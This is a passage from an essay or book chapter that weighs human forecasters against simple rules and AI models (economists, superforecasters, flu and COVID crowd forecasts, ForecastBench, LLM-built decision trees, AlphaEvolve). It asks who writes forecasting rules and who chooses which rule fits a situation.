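Most of the judges in the studies that Meehl inspired worked on cases much like earlier ones. A defender of human judgment can accept those studies' results and still expect people to do better when conditions change, the possibility that Collins left open. To test this, people and simple rules would have to forecast the same changing quantity, such as an interest rate or the number of infections, at the same time. Nobody seems to have run the complete test, but several researchers have run parts of it.

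### Economists and interest rates

Sherden's comparison of economists with simple rules, in *The Fortune Sellers* (1998), comes close to answering this question. The economists were more accurate than the rules on stable quantities and less accurate on volatile ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues add that economists and rules were about equally accurate in the "middle ground", for example on economic growth.

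Gigerenzer's advice to rely on people in unstable situations rests on the idea that human intelligence copes best with uncertainty. If that were so, the economists should have done best against the rules on interest rates and worst on government spending, but the reverse happened. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, cite the result as support for the idea that simple rules do well in volatile conditions. It does support that, but it also means that trained people lost to simple rules in those conditions.

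Some arithmetic shows why volatile quantities are hard for a forecaster. Suppose that an interest rate typically moves by 0.5 points in a quarter, up as often as down, and that nobody can tell which way it will go. The recency heuristic predicts no change, so its average squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. An economist who predicts a move of 0.3 points every quarter, but only guesses the direction, has an average squared error of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. In general, let s be the typical size of the real moves, d the typical size of the moves she predicts, and r the correlation between the two. If both average zero, then

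her error = s² + d² − 2 × r × s × d.

She beats the recency heuristic only if the correlation r is greater than d / 2s, which here is 0.3. A more cautious economist who predicts moves of 0.1 points needs only a correlation above 0.1. Government spending is probably easier to predict because legislators settle much of it in advance, so an economist who reads the budget has a good idea of which way it will move.

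Sherden's finding is decades old, and professional economists often start from a statistical model and then adjust it, so this was not a test of judgment alone. It is still one of the few comparisons that separate results by how volatile the quantity was, and the result counts against human judgment.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much longer test on politics, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over roughly two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave tens of thousands of probabilities. For a typical question, they divided 100% among three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending staying about the same, rising or falling. Tetlock scored several mechanical methods on the same questions. The crudest gave each outcome a one-third probability, and others predicted that whatever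 had been happening would continue.

The experts did only slightly better than a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. Crude extrapolation beat most of the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and undergraduates who had read short briefings did worse than both.

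Tetlock's period included the collapse of the Soviet Union, which no rule that extends the past could have predicted. Extrapolation did better on average because most countries, in most years, go on much as before. A forecaster can be good at spotting change and still score worse than extrapolation on average. Suppose 10 of 100 questions turn out to involve a big change, and each forecast is scored by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the change happened, 0 if not). This is the Brier score, and lower is better.

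| | Rule: always gives a change 10% | Expert: gives 60% before a change, 30% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 90 questions without a change | 0.01 each | 0.09 each |
| 10 questions with a change | 0.81 each | 0.16 each |
| Average | 0.090 | 0.097 |

The expert sees something that the rule misses, and her error on the big changes is about a fifth of the rule's. She still scores worse overall because she gives too many warnings in quiet times. If missing a revolution harms a government far more than a false alarm does, she may be the more useful adviser. Tetlock's overall averages are therefore consistent with a human advantage at moments of change, but they don't show that one exists.

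Forecasters selected and trained by researchers did much better than Tetlock's experts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, generally between a month and a year ahead. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them about an hour of training in probability, and put the most accurate 2% into teams. These "superforecasters" stayed ahead of the other volunteers in later years, so luck can't explain their results.

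The tournament mainly compared people with other people. Its organisers also chose questions on which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which left out many easy wins for a rule that always predicts no change. The tournament is strong evidence that some people forecast far better than others, but weak evidence about how the best of them compare with a simple rule.

### Drawing the flu curve

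The study in which the recency heuristic beat Google Flu Trends included no human forecasters, but volunteers had already been forecasting the CDC's flu figures in a separate project, Epicast. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues describe it in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (2017). The Epicast website showed volunteers the current season's flu curve so far, the curves of past seasons and a feed of flu news. Each week they drew how they thought the curve would continue, for the whole country and for ten regions, and Epicast used the median of their drawings as its forecast. In the 2014–15 season 48 people took part, about 16 of them in an average week, and in 2015–16 23 people took part, about 12 in an average week. Some were public health experts and others were laypeople, and the experts were slightly more accurate.

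Their rivals were four statistical systems, two in each season, that had done well in the CDC's forecasting contest. One of them, ArcheFilter, is based on the assumption that all flu seasons share a basic shape, which the program shifts and stretches to fit the current season.

People did best at short range. Epicast's forecasts for the next four weeks were closer than those of each of the four systems more than half the time. ArcheFilter was closer than Epicast more often on the height and timing of the season's peak, though not significantly so. When Farrow and colleagues scored the probabilities attached to the forecasts, the statistical systems did better on the peak in almost every comparison. Epicast was among the contest's winners in both seasons. Much of its accuracy came from pooling people's forecasts, since the median drawing beat all but one of the regular participants across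 all the targets.

Farrow and colleagues did not test the recency heuristic, which on their website would have meant drawing a flat line from the latest figure. It would probably have beaten the crowd of volunteers at one point in the 2015–16 season, when flu peaked exceptionally late. About ten weeks before the peak, the volunteers drew the rise too early in several regions. Flu stayed near its off-season level for several more weeks, and some of the volunteers' forecasts missed by more than half of the true figure. Farrow and colleagues warn that seeing past seasons pulls people towards a typical one, which is "almost certainly harmful" in a very unusual epidemic.

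Farrow and colleagues ran a harder test when chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, invaded the Americas. Twelve experts forecast the number of cases in 55 countries and territories, with almost no earlier outbreaks to go by. Even one week ahead, fewer than a third of the pooled forecasts came within 10% of the true count, and ten weeks ahead more than half were off by over 50%. The experts' entry ranked in the top quarter of a government contest but was not one of the six winners. Farrow and colleagues say that one strength of human judgment is making reasonable predictions about unprecedented events, but they also say that Epicast works best for regularly recurring events with plenty of past data. The chikungunya results fit the second claim better.

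### COVID-19 in Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found the best evidence for the human side. From October 2020 to March 2021, volunteers forecast weekly cases and deaths in the two countries up to four weeks ahead. The researchers pooled these into a crowd forecast and compared it with three others:

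- **The ensemble** was the median of the models that other research teams had submitted, about five of them on average.
- **The renewal model** estimated how many people each infected person was infecting, and assumed that this number would stay the same.
- **The convolution model**, which forecast only deaths, took a share of the reported cases and added a delay.

Every forecast gave a range as well as a central figure. The score is a version of the average error that also penalises ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome. Bosse and colleagues divided each score by the ensemble's, so a number below 1 means a better forecast than the ensemble's. These are the results two weeks ahead:

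| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

Case numbers can change sharply when a government closes restaurants or changes who can get a test. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so they are easier to calculate. The crowd beat the ensemble on cases but lost on deaths, which is the pattern Gigerenzer would expect and the opposite of Sherden's.

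The clearest shift in conditions came in November 2020. Germany went into a partial lockdown at the start of the month and tightened its criteria for testing on 11 November. When cases stopped rising, all the forecasts overshot, but the crowd adjusted fastest and the ensemble slowest. The crowd also adjusted fastest when the trend turned in Poland that month. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the participants may have known about the lockdown and the new testing rules, which the renewal model could not take into account.

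This is a real advantage, but it comes from having more information, and it is unclear whether the crowd also beat a simple rule. The website first showed participants the latest figure repeated for the coming weeks, which is the recency heuristic, and they moved the line if they disagreed. The study's main scores don't include that starting line. The flat line would also have missed the turn, but it would not have overshot as the renewal model did by extending the exponential growth.

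The crowd was also small. Thirty-two people took part, but most stopped after their first week, and a typical forecast pooled six of them. The only two who took part every week were study authors. Participants were also overconfident. The ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 90% of the time did so only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

In other research on COVID-19, pooled human forecasts often outperformed computational models (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*). In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up to the German and Polish study, the crowd did about as well as an ensemble of models on both cases and deaths in the summer of 2021, though the result depended on details of the scoring. People and models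 also seem to make different mistakes. When Bosse and colleagues added the crowd and the renewal model to the ensemble, its error in forecasting cases two weeks ahead fell by about 10%.

### AI forecasters against people

The machines in the epidemic studies were fairly small models that used little data except past counts. The crowd's ability to follow the news was likely one of its advantages in November 2020, but large language models can now use the news too, and they compete with the best human forecasters.

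Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe one such competition, ForecastBench, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, AI systems receive 500 yes/no questions about the future. Half come from data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a particular 30-day period. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will kill or injure at least 100 soldiers by a certain date. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The median forecast by members of the public had dropped to 22nd place, from second behind the superforecasters a year earlier.

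In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the competition, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score they are compared with is two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute says the comparison is becoming less reliable.

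The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same live questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI programs (bots). It compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when the contest covered 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer, a narrow win for the professionals that was far from statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, as nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring and four did in the summer.

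de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. He had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and by August 2026 AI programs held five of the top ten places in an open tournament on the same website. He works with a company that makes such programs, but the rankings are public.

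### Repeating the market price

AI forecasters also have trouble beating a very simple rule, repeating the market price. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the price from ten days before the deadline, which serves as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none did reliably better. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

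Dominus also looked at models that ForecastBench runs twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Like the economist who guesses which way interest rates will move, these models lost accuracy when they departed from the simple forecast.

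The price combines the bets of many traders, so a program that copies it relies on their judgment. The result shows that most AI systems add nothing to what the traders have already worked out, and that a few of the best systems, along with the superforecasters, may add a little. It doesn't show that simple rules beat people in general.

Some AI forecasters are given a simple rule in their instructions. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is the same idea as Tetlock's extrapolation rules, and a person wrote it into the prompt.

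### How few tests isolate a change

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* restates the case for people, quoting the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, who says that when data are sparse and the environment is in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition." But people also have only the past to go on. In November 2020 the crowd probably did better because it used more relevant information, the news of a lockdown, which a program that reads the news can also use.

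To settle the matter, researchers would need to have people, a simple rule and a good machine forecast the same quantity before and after a break, and score the two periods separately. None of these tests does all of that:

| Test | People | Did they face a simple rule? | How people did | Did it isolate a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic forecasts | Professional economists | Yes | Won on stable quantities, lost on volatile ones | Only by sorting quantities |
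| Political forecasts to 2005 | 284 experts | Yes | Most lost to extrapolation | No |
| IARPA tournament | Volunteers, some trained | Not in the main comparisons | The top 2% were far ahead of other people | No |
| Flu, 2014–16 | Crowd of mixed skill | No | Ahead of the models at short range, weaker on the peak | No, but one season peaked late |
| Chikungunya | 12 experts | No | Top quarter of entries | The disease was new to the region |
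| COVID-19, 2020–21 | Crowd of about six | Only as a starting line | Won on cases, lost on deaths | One turn in each country |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters in 2024 | Yes, the market price | Level with the best AI | No |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 10 professionals | No | Level with the best bots | No |

The best case for people therefore rests on a turning point in two countries in one month, with a handful of forecasters. It deserves a follow-up, since adjusting quickly after a lockdown is the kind of skill people are said to have. But the follow-up would have to include AI systems that read the news, which weren't good enough to compete in 2020.

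AI progress is another fast-changing subject, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

People may still be better than AI at forecasting what would happen if something changed. One such conditional question is how a party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, whereas an ordinary forecasting question is whether the party will win. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional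 questions in November 2026, but they were relying on impressions and expected better measurements within a few months.

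## Who writes the rule?

A defender of human judgment can accept all these results and still argue that a person has to find a rule before a machine can apply it, since people wrote many of the simple rules that did well. Managers chose the nine-month cut-off for telling active customers from lost ones. Economists at the Bank of England advised on the tree for predicting bank failures. The recency heuristic for flu came from research on the human mind.

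### What people seem to be good at

Dawes made the classic version of this claim. His studies found that experts combine cues badly, but he thought they were much better at selecting cues, and that no formula could replace an expert in deciding "what to look for". His own experiments relied on such knowledge, because he chose the cues' weights at random but not whether each cue counted for or against. If he had chosen that at random too, his predictions would have been negatively correlated with the outcomes as often as positively.

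Choosing cues also means searching through many combinations. If a hospital records 50 facts about each patient with chest pain, there are 19,600 ways to pick three of them for a decision tree. A doctor never considers most of these, because she knows something about how hearts fail.

A person wrote the 13 statements in Lichtman's method for forecasting American presidential elections, and a person has to judge whether some of them are true, such as the one about a candidate's charisma. In 2016 the method forecast a Trump victory when most forecasters expected Clinton to win. This was not a clear success, because Lichtman had written that the method predicts the winner of the national popular vote, which Trump lost that year. In 2024 Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency, so the method's forecast of a Harris victory was wrong by either measure.

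The statements came only partly from a historian's insight. Lichtman developed the method in 1981 with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who looked for patterns that precede earthquakes. They applied the same kind of pattern recognition to elections since 1860. Lichtman knew which questions about an election were worth asking, and a mechanical procedure helped show which answers went with victory or defeat.

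### Bird weights and wing shapes

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), management scholars Felin and Holweg make a broader case for human authors. AI researchers, they argue, usually understand a rational system as one that holds each belief as strongly as the existing evidence supports it. But they point out that people need a theory to know which facts are relevant. A new idea also often has little evidence behind it at first, so somebody has to believe in it enough to produce some. They conclude that a system that learns from past data cannot do this, and that AI should not replace people in decisions under uncertainty.

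Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Later failures supported his conclusion. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The Wrights also studied birds, but they looked at how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. Then they built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

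LeConte used a simple rule with one cue, weight, and the Wrights found better cues. Felin and Holweg are right that no statistical method could have made this discovery from LeConte's records. A program given only each bird's weight and whether it flies would have reached the same conclusion as LeConte, because fitting a model cannot add a variable that is missing from the data.

The example is weaker as evidence about people in general. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose it because the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. A fair test would also count the people whose bold theories failed. Lilienthal and Langley believed in flight too, and inventors of perpetual motion machines also have causal theories. Some sceptics argued from physics as well as from birds. The Wrights stood out because they combined a theory with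 careful experiments, and a machine can in principle do both.

Felin and Holweg's further claim that a language model cannot solve new problems has not held up. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, cite AI systems that have solved open problems in mathematics and found more efficient algorithms. Evaluating the claim that computers cannot work out which inputs matter requires a closer look at how programs write rules.

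### Writing a rule from records

When the records already contain useful cues, a program can write a simple rule without help. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, presented free software that turns a table of past cases into a fast-and-frugal tree. Suppose that a hospital has records of 100 patients with chest pain, 20 of whom had a heart problem. In its basic version, the program takes these steps:

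1. **Find a cut-off for each cue.** For age, the program tries one cut-off after another and calculates the balanced accuracy of each. A cut-off of 50 might flag 18 of the 20 ill patients and leave alone 32 of the 80 healthy ones, which gives (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%. A cut-off of 65 might flag 14 and leave alone 64, which gives (70% + 80%) / 2 = 75%. The program keeps 65.
2. **Rank the cues.** Suppose that the ST change on the electrocardiogram scores 80%, age 75% and the use of nitroglycerin 65%. The program puts them in that order and drops any cues beyond the best few.
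3. **Build every possible tree.** Each question before the last can end the decision in one of two ways, by sending the patient to coronary care or to a regular bed. Three questions therefore allow 2 × 2 = 4 trees, and m questions allow 2 to the power of m − 1.
4. **Score the trees on the past patients and keep the best.**

The four trees might perform as follows. The last two columns show each tree's score, first with both kinds of error counted equally, then with catching ill patients counted four times as much as keeping healthy ones out of coronary care.

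| First question can end in | Second question can end in | Ill patients sent to coronary care | Healthy patients kept out | Equal weights | Ill patients count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | Coronary care | 95% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Coronary care | Regular bed | 85% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Regular bed | Coronary care | 70% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Regular bed | Regular bed | 50% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.59 |

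With equal weights, the program picks the tree in the second row, which has the same shape as the one Green and Mehr wrote for the Michigan hospital. With the other weights, it picks the tree in the first row. The program writes the tree, but a person has to decide how bad each error is. When Phillips and colleagues tested the software on ten real data sets, its trees predicted about as well as regression and random forests.

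Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested how quickly programs learn one-cue rules, rules like take-the-best, and tallying. On 63 data sets, the programs made substantial progress with a few training cases, although one might expect a program to need thousands where a person needs a handful.

A single cue shows why. Suppose that the school with worse attendance has the higher drop-out rate in 80% of pairs, but the program doesn't know which way attendance points. It sees one pair and assumes that all others will go the same way. It then has the direction right with probability 0.8, so its accuracy on new pairs is

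0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the program goes by the majority of three pairs, its accuracy rises to about 74%, and with five pairs to about 77%. Unlimited data would bring it only to 80%. The program therefore needs little data to learn whether a cue counts for or against, which Dawes supplied by hand.

Finding the cue is harder. A useless cue will point the same way in all five pairs by luck about one time in 16, so if a program searches 160 useless cues, about ten will look perfect. With so few cases, the program needs some other reason to prefer attendance to the school's postcode, and a teacher's knowledge would help here.

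With plenty of data, programs select cues well. Jung and colleagues, who published the two-cue rule for missed court dates, used a method they call select, regress and round. A program adds cues one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the predictions most, and stops after a few. It then fits a regression to those cues, rescales the weights and rounds them to small whole numbers. Suppose the weights are 1.4 for an earlier missed date, 0.9 for being under 25 and 0.2 for having no job, and the largest allowed number is 3. Multiplying by 3 / 1.4 gives 3, 1.9 and 0.4, which round to 3, 2 and 0. The checklist then has two items, an earlier missed date for three points and being under 25 for two.

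In 22 other data sets, Jung and colleagues again found that such checklists performed about as well as random forests given all the cues. No expert needed to choose the cues, but people had decided years earlier what courts and hospitals should record about each case.

### Writing a rule from the names of the cues

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what cues mean, so they can suggest a rule before anyone has collected data. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, gave four models only the names of the available cues and the outcome to predict, and asked for a tree at most two questions deep. They used 15 small data sets to compare these trees with ones that an algorithm had fitted to data. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule misses cases or raises false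 alarms.

The language models' trees were worse on average, by 0.15 to 0.22 points depending on the model, but better on four of the 15 data sets (27%). Some of the public data sets may have been in the models' training text, so Knauer and colleagues included two private ones. On recovery after an injury to muscles or bones, the four models' trees scored 0.59 to 0.62 and the fitted tree 0.45. On recovery from a torn knee ligament, GPT-4o's tree scored 0.66 and the fitted tree 0.49, but the other three models' trees did no better than the fitted one. So on some very small data sets, trees based on general knowledge predicted better than trees fitted to the data.

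In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) had a language model estimate the probabilities that a tree-fitting algorithm would normally calculate from data. They describe the results as competitive with fitted trees. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) later tested the method in *From Prompts to Trees*. It got 56% of cases right on average, while CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, got 64% from only two labelled cases per class.

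Qiu and colleagues got better results by giving the language model a smaller role. The model proposes single questions, such as whether a patient's glucose is at least 140, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. A separate program arranges the questions into a tree. It starts with the highest-rated questions and, among those, picks the one that best separates the few labelled cases. For example, if the glucose and body weight questions tie for the highest rating, but only the glucose question separates two diabetic patients from two healthy ones, the glucose question goes at the top. The model then reviews the answer at the end of each path and can change it.

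With two labelled cases per class, these trees averaged 75% accuracy across eight data sets, compared with 68% for logistic regression. On one data set, logistic regression overtook the trees once it had 48 labelled cases, as one would expect if prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce. When Qiu and colleagues hid the cue names and task description, the language models' own predictions became much less accurate. The models were therefore relying on what the cues mean, as doctors do when they pick cues.

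In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's GPT-5 work more like an analyst. It could inspect the data, propose a question, test it, and cut or replace branches over as many as 20 rounds, at a cost of up to 30 cents per tree. Its trees beat carefully tuned CART trees on 16 of 17 small data sets, though complex models were still more accurate on most of them.

| Study | What the language model received | Opponent | Result |
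|---|---|---|---|
| Knauer and colleagues | Names of the cues | Trees fitted to data | Worse on average, better on 4 of 15 data sets |
| Carrasco and colleagues, as tested by Qiu and colleagues | Names of the cues | CART with two cases per class | 56% right against 64% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Names, plus a program that used two cases per class | CART with the same cases | 75% right against 64% |
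| Yakushev and colleagues | Names, a description and all the training data | Tuned CART | Better on 16 of 17 data sets |

One experiment by Yakushev and colleagues is directly relevant to the missing column in LeConte's records. They removed the column for glucose, the most obvious cue, from a diabetes data set. They told GPT-5 only in a short note that glucose would be available when the decision tree was used. GPT-5 used its general knowledge to decide how to add glucose to the tree. The finished tree did about as well as one built with the glucose data and better than trees without glucose. A program can therefore use a cue for which it has no past data. But the researchers told GPT-5 that the cue existed, and doctors had discovered long ago that glucose matters in diabetes.

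### Programs that test their own rules

The Wright brothers also created new evidence, and machines now do some of this. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves computer code by trial and error. People supply a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it. Language models suggest changes, the system scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

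Google used it to improve the rule that decides which computer in a data centre gets the next job. If a job uses up a computer's processors while most of its memory is free, nobody can use that memory. AlphaEvolve found a rule with two cues. Let c be the share of the computer's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to the computer with the highest

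score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One computer has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The job goes to the first computer, which is left with processors and memory in the same proportion as before. The second would have been left with 2 processors and 28 gigabytes, and most of that memory would probably have been useless.

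The new rule beat the one Google was already using and recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Google also preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, because the rule performed better and engineers could understand and fix it. Gigerenzer celebrates this kind of success for simple rules, but in this case a machine wrote the rule.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that ran the whole cycle of theory and experiment to find out how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. In each cycle, language models write two competing theories as short programs and design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices. The system recruits participants online, compares their choices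 with each theory's predictions, and replaces the weaker theory.

Starting from take-the-best and tallying, AutoCog arrived after five cycles at a different rule, in which extra points count for less when a rating is already high. Suppose one expert rates product A 1 and product B 0, while an equally reliable expert rates A 4 and B 5. Adding up the ratings gives a tie, but people tend to prefer A, which has the advantage at the low end. In a new experiment, for which the researchers had published their predictions beforehand, participants chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time. A related prediction, that the same difference matters less when all the ratings are higher, got weaker support, with a gap of three percentage points.

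This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines cannot generate new evidence for an idea. But the problem was much narrower than flight. People chose the task, limited the possible experiments and theories, and supplied the two starting theories. AutoCog also looked for rules that describe how people choose, not rules that would help them choose better.

A neural network can also arrive at familiar heuristics without anybody programming them. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, asked a language model to invent thousands of realistic prediction problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and trained a network on them. When the problems listed the cues in order of importance, the network relied mostly on one cue, much like take-the-best. When all the cues pointed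 in the same direction, it gave them nearly equal weight, like tallying. When the problems had neither feature, it used several cues with unequal weights.

The researchers compared their network with a one-cue rule, an equal-weights rule, an ordinary neural network and a similar network trained on problems that people had designed. Their network best described the choices of an estimated 73% of participants in an experiment with two cues and 63% in one with four. These figures measure how closely the network resembles people, not how good its decisions are. The researchers add that deciding which features of an environment matter still takes scientific judgment.

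Some assistive agents learn simple rules about the people they work with. An agent described in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) picks out relevant cues and learns fast-and-frugal trees that predict what each teammate will do next. It revises the trees when its predictions keep failing.

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, built a household agent that works out what vague requests mean. It groups object features that occur together more often than chance would predict. If 10 of 100 objects give off light and 10 contain bulbs, chance would put both features in about one object. If 8 objects have both, the combination is eight times as common as expected, and the agent treats it as a concept. It might then learn that a user often wants a light source after picking up something to read. When the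 user says "switch it on", the agent adds up weighted evidence like this to decide which object they mean. In a simulated home, it interpreted requests better than systems based on language models. The program formed the concepts, but the basic features came from object descriptions that people had checked.

### Researchers and language models pick cues

Few studies have had people and machines pick cues for the same problem, but an experiment by Li and colleagues comes close. They asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from various fields and 25 language models to predict which features distinguish academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from those that do not. Participants picked the most important features and their direction, then the most important pairs of features. The researchers scored these answers against the patterns that a machine-learning analysis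 found in a large sample of papers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance.

| Task | Average researcher | Average language model | Researchers pooled | Language models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The average language model matched or beat the average researcher on each task in the table. On pairs of gender features, both did about as well as chance. On single features, pooling helped the researchers more than the models, because the researchers' errors differed more from each other and so cancelled out better. The pooled researchers were clearly ahead on race, but their lead on gender could be due to chance. They were also ahead on single features when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal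 size.

The language models also wrote more elaborate theories than the researchers did. Independent raters, who did not know who wrote each theory, preferred the models' theories, but the extra complexity did not come with better predictions. The researchers got more accuracy from simpler theories, which gives Gigerenzer's view some support.

This is mixed evidence for Dawes's view that people are good at selecting cues. A group of different people may still select simple cues better than a group of language models, but one expert is probably no better than one model. The models may also have benefited from having many papers of this kind in their training data. A separate panel of scholars had already listed the features, so the experiment did not test whether people or models would have thought of them.

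### What remains for people to write

When a language model puts glucose at the top of a tree, it uses what doctors have written over many decades. Those doctors deserve the credit, but their knowledge gives no advantage to a manager or doctor who competes with the model today, since both can use it. Someone on the spot may know facts that nobody has written down, such as that a rival shop is about to open across the street. Qiu and colleagues warn that their trees may be inaccurate when a problem lies outside the language model's knowledge. Local facts give a person an advantage until she types them into the prompt, as Yakushev and colleagues did with their note about glucose.

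People also decide what a rule is for. The court checklist predicts missed court dates because Jung and colleagues chose that outcome, although a judge may care more about new crimes. Google's engineers decided how to score AlphaEvolve's rules. Yakushev and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reduce the gender bias in a decision tree that predicts people's incomes. The gap between men and women shrank, and the tree became slightly less accurate. No data set can settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A program could also propose a target, but the people affected by a rule have a reason to want a say in it, whether or not they would forecast better than the program.

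The claim that people write better rules is most plausible where there are no records, such as at the start of a new disease. An algorithm like FFTrees cannot build a tree without data, while a doctor can reason from similar diseases. A language model can do this too, and Knauer and colleagues showed that it sometimes writes a useful tree without data. However, they made comparisons only with algorithms, as did Qiu and Yakushev and their colleagues, and none of these researchers asked experts to write a rival tree. Researchers could test the claim directly by asking doctors and language models to write a three-question tree for a new disease in its first week, then scoring both on the patients who arrive afterwards.

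## Who decides which rule fits the situation?

After a doctor has written a good three-question tree for a new disease, somebody still has to decide which patients to use it on, and notice when the disease has changed so much that the tree no longer works. Gigerenzer's case for human judgment is strongest here. It requires people to see which rule suits the situation, as the parent in the crocodile story does, and to drop a rule that has stopped working, but not to write better rules than machines or apply them more reliably. Psychologists call choosing a rule the strategy selection problem. *The environment matters* describes it as the question of whether people are good at "deciding how to decide".

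### When a rule fits

Neth and Gigerenzer describe the adaptive toolbox as a changing collection, because people can combine parts of one heuristic with another. Simon's satisficing rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Someone who combines it with tallying might rent the first flat that meets four of her six requirements.

Neth and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational if it matches the structure of the environment and its user has the abilities it needs, so no heuristic is rational in itself. Using last week's figure as this week's forecast works for flu but would badly mislead a toyshop in the first week of January. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* describes ecological rationality as the study of choosing the right model for a situation, and sets the goal of a map showing practitioners where each kind of model does best.

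Mathematicians have worked out which rule fits in some situations. Suppose that a school's drop-out rate depends on a weighted sum of three yes/no cues, each of which points to a higher rate. School A has only the most important cue, and school B has the other two. The table shows which school each rule picks as having the higher rate.

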